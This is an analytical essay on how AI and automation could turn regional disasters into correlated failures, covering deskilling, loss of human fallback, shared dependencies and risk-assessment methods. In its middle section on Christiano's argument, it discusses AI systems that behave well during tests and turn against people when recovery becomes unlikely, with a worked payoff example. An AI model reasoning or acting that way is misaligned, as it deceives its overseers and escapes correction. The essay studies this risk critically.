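The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

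The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

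The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as they would if those initial rates had been partly luck. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either AI made them less attentive in general, or something else lowered detection during those months.

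*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
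| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the many months of the study could have hidden a loss of skill.

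Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the effect might fade in doctors who stop using AI permanently. But an unexpected outage is more like the Polish situation, because a hospital that loses its AI in a heatwave depends on people who were using it the day before, and they may not have time to readjust.

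Other studies are more encouraging. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline after AI arrived. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result a "reassuring signal". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with AI later did better colonoscopies, but it followed only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

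### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Newer experiments randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which makes cause and effect clearer. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot, which they removed for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had not. But the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have left more weak participants in the AI group.

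A second experiment tested everyone beforehand to avoid this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may have other causes. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

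These sessions were too short to erode a professional skill, so they are better evidence about effort and practice. They suggest that how staff use AI may matter more than whether they use it.

### Pilots who can steer but lose their place

Airlines have relied on automation for much longer than hospitals have. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). With the autopilot off, most could still scan the instruments and steer well, even though few practised regularly.

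The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. The researchers also disabled the fault alerts and made the airspeed readings unreliable. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

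Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that monitoring the automation closely may preserve navigation skills. They did not test pilots who had flown without automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill the 16 pilots had lost.

Manual flying skills can deteriorate as well. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew manual approaches less precisely. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues compared 24 pilots, some of whom had gone up to two years without flying. Knowledge of how the automated systems work together seemed to fade faster than other knowledge. A crew could therefore lose some of the knowledge it needs to work out why the automation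 has failed.

Weak manual skills have contributed to accidents. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Faulty airspeed readings made the automatic system hand control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled. Investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

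### Why nobody notices the decline

While automation works, a fallback crew has little chance to make the mistakes that would reveal lost skill, and the crew itself may not notice the loss. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed their instrument flying was still good. When they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, their performance on every one was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

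Monitoring can even discourage pilots from practising manual flight. In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), which covers just over 20 airlines, some respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because the airline's data system might flag a small deviation. Less experienced pilots, who probably need more practice, also fly by hand less. Of the airlines surveyed, 30% admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency.

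Drills held soon after training can give false confidence. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in defibrillation and emergency airway care declines within four to six months of training. A hospital that holds a refresher course every January and a drill every February may pass every drill and still have staff who are out of practice in the July heat. Some skill usually remains, however. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about three-quarters of their gain in speed after a year.

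Employers also have a financial reason to let skills fade. Suppose a well-practised crew would save a utility $1 million each time its AI fails, and keeping the crew in practice costs $50,000 a year. If the AI fails once in ten years, practice is worth $100,000 a year. If it fails once in 50 years, that falls to $20,000, and the utility saves money by stopping the practice. The calculation may be right for one utility, but it leaves out the possibility that every neighbouring utility has done the same and they all need skilled crews in the same week.

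*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mathematically models a firm's choice of how much to involve its workers when it uses AI. In the model, involving workers can bring the most benefit when the AI is moderately reliable, because people learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails. More reliable AI therefore does not always lead a firm to involve its workers less. Firms that compete for staff may also invest in skills because workers want jobs that teach them something.

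### How automation can cover for missing staff

Automation can also be the best protection against losing staff. Software keeps running when workers have influenza or heatstroke, or are at home with a sick child. If a plant can run itself for a week, a 40% absence rate may do little harm. Remote control also lets one engineer look after several sites without travelling through the heat, and fewer people have to work in dangerous conditions.

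AI can also make replacement workers more useful. The U.S. government suggested filling gaps with contractors, retired staff and people from other jobs, who would all need guidance. In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Singh and colleagues cite a study of customer-support workers in which AI also helped the least experienced most.

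Supporters can add that the evidence of lost skill is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence as one contested medical study, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It also notes that people and AI working together are often more capable than before. A modest loss of manual skill might be acceptable if automation prevents many more failures than it causes.

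The case for using AI to guide replacement staff is convincing when the usual staff are missing and the AI still works. It is weaker when heat has disabled both, because the replacements then have no AI to guide them. AI can also mislead people in unfamiliar situations. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI made consultants more productive on tasks it could do well but worsened their work on tasks beyond its abilities, because they relied on its answers. An experienced operator might recognise bad advice that a replacement would follow.

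### A water-treatment plant with fewer operators

A typical water treatment plant takes water from a river and adds a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together. The clumps settle, filters remove most of the remaining dirt, and chlorine kills germs. Software can manage much of this by measuring how cloudy the water is and how much chlorine it contains, then adjusting the doses and cleaning the filters.

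People still calibrate the sensors, repair the pumps and unload the chemicals. If a chlorine sensor reads too high, the software will add too little chlorine, and its display will look normal. Automated plants also still need chemical deliveries. If a plant has 20 days of chlorine in stock and hot weather raises consumption by a quarter, the stock will last 16 days, however few operators the plant needs. *Water and Wastewater Sector Pandemic Influenza Planning Guidelines* (2007) warns that unprepared utilities could run out of staff, equipment or supplies.

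An invented example shows how staffing changes the risk. A region has ten plants, and each worker has a 40% chance of being absent for a critical fortnight, independently of the others. A manual plant has six operators and needs at least two. An automated plant that keeps its six operators needs only one, or two to run it by hand if its control system fails. The region could instead automate all ten plants and replace the operators with three specialists shared by the whole region. The plants would then run unattended, but at least one specialist must be available to repair a control system if it fails. There is a 20% chance that a shared cause, such as heat or a faulty update, makes all ten control systems fail during the fortnight.

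| Staffing | Chance that a given plant stops | Chance that all ten stop |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, six operators at each plant | 4.1% | Almost zero |
| Automated, six operators kept at each plant | 1.1% | Almost zero |
| Automated, three specialists for all ten plants | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Both kinds of automation make each plant about a third as likely to stop. With the three specialists, though, the region has a 1.3% chance of losing all its treated water at once. Someone who judged the plants one at a time would probably choose the specialists anyway, because they cost much less than 60 operators.

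Keeping the operators helps only if they stay in practice. If they lose so much skill that running a plant by hand takes four of them instead of two, the chance that a given plant stops rises from 1.1% to 9.4%, more than twice the risk before automation.

The near-zero figures are too optimistic, because real absences are not independent. A closed road or a blackout could keep operators away from several plants at once. Even so, people who live near different plants are less likely to be absent together than three specialists who share an office. The region could lower the risk by basing the specialists in different towns and training some local operators to restart the control system.

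## Whether a regional disaster could become a global catastrophe

Almost any regional disaster would have to spread to other regions to become a global catastrophe. The common threshold is about 800 million deaths, more than the population of Europe. Even in South Asia, home to some two billion people, a disaster would have to kill two in five to reach it. A region that loses all its treated water can bring in tankers, spare parts and engineers from elsewhere, but its people are in much more danger if no other region has help to send.

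### Christiano's point of no recovery

Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that automation could eventually make it possible for a regional disaster to become a global catastrophe. In his account, companies and governments give AI systems more and more work because the systems are useful. Occasionally a system fails badly, and people fix the problem. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, so they get no warning strong enough to justify expensive changes. At some point society becomes so dependent on these systems that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure".

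Society could pass that point without an immediate catastrophe. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible at such a time. The shock would also cause a few systems to fail. Those failures would make the disturbance larger and push other systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and frightened people would make mistakes as well.

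Christiano was describing what might happen if researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their makers want. He thought they were more likely to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

One of the two dangers the argument combines is simple malfunction. Systems stop working or make bad decisions, as in the London hospital outage, but they do not resist repair.

The other danger is systems that seek influence. Christiano suggests that training could produce such systems by accident, and that they would pass their tests because behaving well is a good way to gain it. They would cooperate as long as people could shut them down.

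An invented example shows how a disaster could change an AI system's behaviour. Suppose a system has 10 units of influence and keeps them if it cooperates with people. If it turns against them, it ends up with 15 units if they cannot recover and none if they can. When people have a 95% chance of recovering, turning against them yields 0.75 units on average, so the system cooperates. If a disaster cuts that chance to 20%, turning against them yields 12 units on average, so cooperating is no longer the system's best option, even though its goal is the same.

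According to Christiano, the main difference from an ordinary accident is that people would afterwards face capable systems they probably could not get rid of.

### Objections to the argument

In the discussion that followed, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another and strengthen society's protections. In the example above, if the disaster left the winner with only 8 units, the system would cooperate even if it were certain to win.

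Ngo also doubted that the systems could coordinate. Ngo argued that society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but the severity of that outcome does not make it likely. Wei Dai, another participant, replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without any strong agreement among them. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

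Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's description obscured the story's ending, in which AI systems control military force. Christiano agreed that he had understated the destruction, but replied that people would probably lose control well before an AI army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail. He also worried that talk of armies would make unity look like a solution, when it would only delay the problem.

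One reader who later returned to the argument found it too vague to predict anything, and became less confident in the scenario. The argument does not specify what the failing systems would be doing, what separates a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one, or whether AI would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure.

### Six premises

The malfunction version can be made more precise by splitting it into six premises:

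1. AI runs services that people need to survive.
2. These services share dependencies.
3. One event can disable those dependencies together.
4. The fallback is missing.
5. Failures spread faster than people can repair them.
6. No unaffected region can help.

All six conditions have to be true at the same time. If each had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all six would be 1 in 64. At 90% each, it would be 53%. But one heatwave can break equipment, keep staff at home and slow repairs, so the conditions aren't independent, and multiplying their chances probably gives too low a figure.

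AI mostly does not run vital services today. Power companies, for example, use it mainly for advice. But vital services already depend heavily on ordinary software, and failures of that software give some idea of the harm an AI failure could cause. When the London hospitals lost most of their clinical software, they still kept up most of their planned admissions.

**The services share dependencies.** This premise has the strongest evidence of the six, but some dependencies are shared more widely than others. Power and cooling are mostly local or regional, while AI models, code and software updates can be shared worldwide. A heatwave in one region does not cause a faulty update in another, but it could disrupt distant services that rely on an overheated data centre. It could also overload other regions if the data centre's work moves to them, as happened between Google's London zones.

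**One event can disable several systems together.** The failure of London's two hospital data centres shows that this can happen within a city. For larger areas, the evidence is mainly expert opinion. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster-reduction office, used 254 survey responses to identify which of 302 listed hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. It selected ten, including infrastructure disruption. Respondents also named climate change (including heatwaves) and AI as two drivers missing from the list.

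The survey is weak evidence because it ranked hazards by the percentage of people answering about each one who thought it could escalate. International armed conflict scored 100% because 26 people said it could escalate and none disagreed. Flash floods scored only 49%, although more people, 38, thought they could escalate. The scores also measure only whether experts think escalation is possible, so a hazard can score 100% and still be very unlikely to escalate.

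Heat can keep away the crews who would take over if the AI systems failed. Those crews may also be out of practice, though the evidence for lost skills is thin. During COVID-19, staff absence in English hospitals stayed far below the worst planning assumptions. A partial loss of this human fallback is more plausible than a complete one.

**Failures outpace repair.** Most of Italy had electricity again within a day of the 2003 blackout, whereas the London hospitals needed weeks to restore their software. Whether a disaster keeps growing depends on whether systems fail faster than crews can repair them. Suppose each broken installation causes another 0.2 to fail per day, and the region's crews can repair 30 a day. If 100 are broken, 20 more fail each day and the crews catch up, but if 200 are broken, 40 more fail each day and the crews fall further behind.

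The tipping point in this example is 150 broken installations. Outside crews able to repair 20 more a day would raise it to 250. Help from other regions can therefore determine whether a region recovers at all, which makes the sixth premise especially important.

### Heatwaves on several continents

Heatwaves in distant places can have a shared cause. The jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, sometimes forms large waves that stay in place for weeks and bring heat to several regions at once. Kornhuber and colleagues found in 2020 that one such wave pattern links heatwaves in central North America, eastern Europe and eastern Asia. When this pattern or a similar one dominates, the most severe heat is up to 20 times as likely to strike the linked regions together.

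Rogers and colleagues reported in 2022 that simultaneous large heatwaves became about six times as frequent in the northern middle and high latitudes between 1979 and 2019. Warming would cause some of this increase even if the jet stream did not change, because more places would be hot enough on any given day to count as having a heatwave.

These studies weaken the assumption that Europe could rely on North America for engineers or spare computing capacity in a hot July. But most of the heatwaves they include are much milder than the one that stopped the London data centres, and even that one left many neighbouring sites running. July is also winter in Australia, southern Africa and much of South America, so a northern heatwave could leave fewer regions able to help, but it could not directly disable every region.

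### Harvest failures and *Climate Endgame*

Food shortages are the most plausible way for regional heat to kill people on other continents. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a projection that the four biggest maize exporters would have a 7% chance of all losing more than 10% of their crop in the same year with 2°C of global warming, and an 86% chance with 4°C.

The projection, by Tigchelaar and colleagues, covers four countries that supply 87% of the world's maize exports. (Kemp and colleagues write "production", but these countries grow only about half of the world's maize.) A 10% loss in all four would remove about 5% of the world's maize, or roughly 2% of all cereals. Much of that maize feeds animals or becomes fuel, and countries hold enough cereal in stock to last several months. A loss of this size would raise prices and could cause hunger in poor importing countries,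 but it would be far too small to starve a tenth of humanity. Larger losses, several bad years in a row or damage to other crops would be more dangerous.

Governments can make a shortage worse by banning food exports. Russia banned grain exports in 2010 after losing much of its wheat in a heatwave, and world prices rose sharply. A country unaffected by a disaster may do the same to protect its own people. The sixth premise could therefore become true for political reasons, even when there is enough food to share.

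*Climate Endgame* argues that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including societal collapse and human extinction. Kemp and colleagues think a breakdown would probably start in one region and "then cascade up", since systems are unlikely to fail everywhere at once. Like Arnscheidt et al., they see global trade and transport as both a protection and a source of fragility. They propose a research programme but do not estimate how likely such a cascade is.

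One of their figures is that about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, object that the emissions scenario behind this figure is implausible because it assumes heavy use of coal and no climate policy until 2100. They prefer a scenario that leads to 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100, and cite estimates that this would reduce world output in that year by 2–15%. They add that income per person more than doubles in most countries even in a pessimistic economic scenario.

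If Burgess and colleagues are right, the 86% figure for maize depends on more warming than is likely this century, although the 7% figure still applies. Richer countries would also have more resources to help one another. But average income is a poor measure of whether help would arrive in a crisis, and the same economic growth could make countries more dependent on automation.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, agree that such high emissions look unlikely, but argue that lower emissions could warm the planet more than expected, and that even modest warming could be catastrophic if societies are fragile. To illustrate this, they divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the planet's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in at least one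 layer is about 5%.

The arithmetic by Kemp and colleagues is correct if the layers are independent, but it assumes that one bad layer is enough. But very high emissions would do less harm if the planet warmed little and societies coped well. Each layer added to their calculation raises the total risk. Christiano's argument, as restated above, fails if any one premise is false, so each added premise lowers the total risk.

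The disaster researcher Ilan Kelman made a different criticism in *Connecting disciplines and decades* (2022), pointing out that accident researchers had studied rare extremes long before *Climate Endgame*, for example in the theory of "normal accidents". In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues agreed that the field has a long history but noted that few of these older ideas deal with human extinction. Accident research is good evidence that failures can cascade through a tightly connected plant, but much weaker evidence that they would cascade through the whole world, where people have more time to disconnect things.

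### How societies have recovered

The historical record is mostly reassuring. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century, yet most of its kingdoms survived. In Hiroshima, some trams were running again three days after the atomic bomb. COVID-19 for a time left no region unaffected, but most places kept their supplies of food, power and water. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that it killed 6–20 million people. They say a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times as bad, but by their own figures it would be roughly 40 to 130 times as bad.

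Kemp and colleagues note that fairly small regional changes in climate have contributed to the collapse of some societies. Even then, people elsewhere carried on, and often so did many people in the affected region.

This record has two weaknesses as evidence about an automated world. Medieval villages could grow their own food with hand tools, so the survivors could keep farming after a third of the people died, whereas a modern city depends on distant farms, fuel and software. Hiroshima could get help from places the bomb had not touched. No automated society has ever lost its main services everywhere at once, so history cannot show whether one would recover.

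The sixth premise is hard to accept as a general rule, because help has usually been available from somewhere, and the known causes of simultaneous heat and crop loss leave large regions able to help. The premise would be more plausible in a world war, or if a software failure disabled services on every continent during a disaster.

### Risks that build up before the trigger

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way a worldwide breakdown could happen. Many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh calls this an "accumulative" catastrophe, in contrast to a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly takes over.

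Her example is set in 2035. By then, AI-made fakes have destroyed trust in the news, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into critical systems, governments watch their citizens closely, and automated trading has made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts lead to a financial crash and riots. Because people no longer trust official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

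Kasirzadeh and Christiano both describe a long period of growing weakness followed by a trigger. In Christiano's incentive version, AI systems seek influence and turn against people when recovery becomes impossible. Kasirzadeh's scenario does not require AI systems to have their own aims, since human attackers and ordinary errors can do the damage. In that scenario, people may also have the means to help one another but no longer trust one another enough to do it, a weakness the six premises leave out.

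However, her trigger is already global. Attacking three continents at once removes much of the outside help from the start, so the scenario does not show how a regional disaster would spread. A coordinated cyberattack is a more plausible trigger than a heatwave because an attacker can choose targets on different continents, though people might also prevent it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that disruption can spread quickly, but not the further claim that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines.

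Kasirzadeh also answers the complaint that her account is too complex to make predictions. She argues that the complexity makes it more realistic and that computer simulations could test it. Without such simulations, the account describes how several risks might combine but can't be used to estimate the chance that they will. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less likely than the decisive one, but that doesn't establish how likely either is.

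### What would happen if solar geoengineering stopped

Solar geoengineering includes the earlier example of latent risk, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It is a useful comparison because researchers have worked out in more detail how a separate disaster could make this helpful technology dangerous. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the planet would warm rapidly, which researchers call "termination shock".

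*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2°C per decade after stratospheric aerosol spraying stops, ten times the rate when the paper was written. Everyone would therefore have a strong reason to keep spraying, but Baum and colleagues argue that a separate catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, could leave society unable to continue. Rapid warming would then hit survivors already struggling. They consider human extinction a plausible worst case but do not estimate the scenario's probability.

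Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, reply that a shock occurs only if the cooling is large and the spraying stops suddenly and stays off for a long time. If spraying resumes within a few months, temperatures will hardly have changed.

The delay has two causes. The particles decay gradually, with 92% left after one month and about half after eight months. The oceans and air also warm slowly, so only about a quarter of the eventual warming from a sudden change arrives within a year, and about half within a decade. If people can tolerate an extra 0.2°C per decade, they can therefore end up to about 0.4°C of cooling at once. Phasing out each full degree of cooling at that rate would take 50 years.

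Parker and Irvine also argue that the equipment would be easy to protect and replace. A large programme would use hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so only a very well organised physical attack could stop it, although a cyberattack might disable the whole system at once. They assume the hardware would cost about $50 billion, which several countries could afford, so if one country stopped, another could take over.

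They conclude that such a system could survive "all but the most extreme catastrophes". Baum and colleagues are concerned with the most extreme ones, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Backups in several countries protect well against a terrorist attack or a change of government, but a nuclear war among those countries could destroy the main system and all its backups in a single common-cause failure.

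The same three conditions can be applied to an AI-run service:

| Condition for a shock | Solar geoengineering | AI-run grid dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on it heavily | It hides more than about 0.4°C of warming | Staff can no longer run the grid without it |
| It stops suddenly | It ends much faster than 50 years per degree | A data centre or its software fails |
| It stays off too long | Longer than several months | Longer than backup power and stored supplies last |

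The biggest difference is the time available. The operators of a geoengineering system would have months to repair it. A data centre running on batteries may have only minutes, as at Google's London site. Other services, such as a water plant with 20 days of chlorine in stock, fall in between.

An AI failure is also easier to contain because its effects can stay local. Termination shock would warm the whole planet no matter where the spraying stopped. If dispatch fails in one city, the weather and the power supply elsewhere stay the same, and other regions can still send help unless their own systems have failed too.

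## How risk assessments treat shared causes

Nuclear engineers have the most experience estimating the chance that safeguards fail together. They had to rethink their methods after a single tsunami disabled almost all the backup power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Both the methods and the revisions are useful for judging how well other assessments deal with shared causes.

### Fault trees and floods

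To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses all power only if the outside grid and two diesel generators fail. The analyst joins those three failures with an AND. If either a broken pump or an empty fuel tank would stop a generator, the analyst joins those two with an OR. Software then lists the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident, which engineers call minimal cut sets. A set with only one failure is the most worrying, because that failure alone would cause the accident.

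A fault tree includes only the causes that somebody thought of. Suppose the grid fails in 5% of years, and each of two backup generators then has a 2% chance of failing. The analyst first treats the generator failures as independent, then adds a beta factor, assuming that 5% of each generator's failures come from shared faults such as bad maintenance. Finally, the analyst adds a flood that disables the grid connection and both generators once in 1,000 years.

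| Causes included | Chance of losing all power in a year |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 50,000 |
| Plus shared generator faults | 1 in 15,000 |
| Plus the flood | 1 in 940 |

The beta factor does not cover floods, because it comes from the records of plants, most of which have never flooded. Analysts therefore study external hazards separately. For floods, they estimate how often water would reach each height, work out which equipment it would disable, and add the result to the fault tree.

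### One wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and its emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. Reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level, and the operator, TEPCO, had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres.

Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. It helped to save two of the six reactors, but three others melted down. Two other air-cooled generators also survived the wave, but they couldn't supply power because their switchgear in the basements had flooded. An analyst who recorded where the generators stood, but not where their switchgear was, would have counted these two as independent backups.

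Failures at some reactors also made conditions worse at others. An explosion at one wrecked cables and hoses that crews had just laid to help another. Hydrogen from a third reactor probably reached a fourth through shared exhaust pipes and exploded there. Most earlier risk studies had considered one reactor at a time, so they left out such effects.

In 2008, TEPCO's own calculations showed that a large earthquake off Fukushima could send water up to 15.7 metres above sea level at the site. The company considered the scenario hypothetical and asked for more research. Better methods alone would not have prevented the accident, because someone also had to act on the results.

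Since then, analysts have worked on methods that cover all the reactors on a site together. The US regulator told plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards. In 2012 it also ordered them to prepare for every reactor on a site losing normal power and its usual source of cooling water at the same time. The order applies whatever the cause, so it still protects a plant whose flood estimate is wrong. That makes it a good model for AI-run systems, which have a much shorter record of failures to learn from.

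### Lists of global catastrophes

The most detailed official assessment of global catastrophe is *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND, a US research organisation, produced for the US government. It examines six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Each has its own chapter, which covers only that hazard's direct effects.

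Willis and colleagues address dependence by naming interactions among the hazards as one of four factors that determine how the risks change. They also treat AI partly as something that could worsen the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and they acknowledge that indirect effects deserve study.

The summary by Willis and colleagues gives each hazard a separate likelihood. It lists a supereruption as occurring about once in 15,000 years and the chance of an AI catastrophe as "deeply uncertain". A planner also needs conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the grid fails during a pandemic, but a table with one row per hazard has no obvious place for them. Willis and colleagues can reasonably defend not making probabilities their main product, because the evidence for many of these risks is sparse.

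The gap matters more when Willis and colleagues turn to protection. For nuclear war, they list stockpiles of food and medicine and plans to keep the government running. For AI, they mark response and recovery as not applicable because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. But a government can apply the approach in the nuclear regulator's order and plan for the loss of AI-run services without knowing what will cause it, just as a plant can prepare to lose power. Willis and colleagues do recommend human oversight and the ability to undo changes to AI systems, which would help with some failures.

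The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, is about 1 in 6 over the next century. That total covers separate estimates, such as 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims and 1 in 1,000 for climate change.

Ord recognises that the total risk depends on how the individual risks are related. Suppose one catastrophe has a 10% chance and another has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one is 28% if they are independent, but only 20% if the first never happens without the second. Dependence lowers the total here because the catastrophes tend to happen together, just as shared heat reduced the number of years in which the imaginary city had an outage.

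A total of this kind leaves out disasters that would be existential only in combination. Ord covers some of these with what he calls risk factors, which raise existential risk without necessarily being existential themselves. He measures a factor by how much the total would fall without it. He estimates that removing the threat of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth, or more than one percentage point. That would make the threat of such a war a bigger contributor than most of the individual catastrophes on his list. Simultaneous failures of vital services could also be a risk factor, but he gives no figure for them.

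Arnscheidt et al. also object to equating risk with a list of hazards. A few researchers have tried to model combinations of hazards. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* projects 19 indicators of growth or decline to 2075, then recombines them to study shocks across AI, climate, synthetic biology and finance. *Scenarios 2075* uses five scenarios and a survey of 145 experts, who did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction. Such models can show how losses might multiply, but modellers have little data for deciding how strongly one shock affects the next.

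### AI assessments in 2026

Assessments of AI increasingly mention shared failure but rarely try to measure it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a separate section on market concentration and single points of failure, and found little research on predicting or preventing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that a fault in one widely used model could affect health care, finance and education at once. It added that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that training models on one another's output could make these shared weaknesses worse.

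The 2026 report also discusses how societies can withstand AI failures, and finds little concrete evidence that the available measures work. Its closest parallel to the heatwave city is New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

Shared failure is within the scope of the European Union's AI rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the code's examples include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. The AI Act itself mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

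Shared causes are hard to identify because each developer assesses only its own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a model is used for. A developer is even less likely to know whether two of its customers share a substation or a repair crew.

Companies that sign the code also agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports could eventually provide an AI equivalent of the nuclear industry's common-cause database. But someone would have to compare reports from different companies, because a joint failure may look like several unrelated ones when each company describes only its own part.

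Developers' own safety frameworks have a similar limitation. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to stronger safeguards for models that reach them. A model used by ten utilities could stay below every threshold and still leave them all short of power on the same evening.

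Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat dependence more explicitly by distinguishing common-cause failures from cascades. They warn that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. If a hospital and a phone network fail within the same hour, an investigator still has to find out whether one caused the other.

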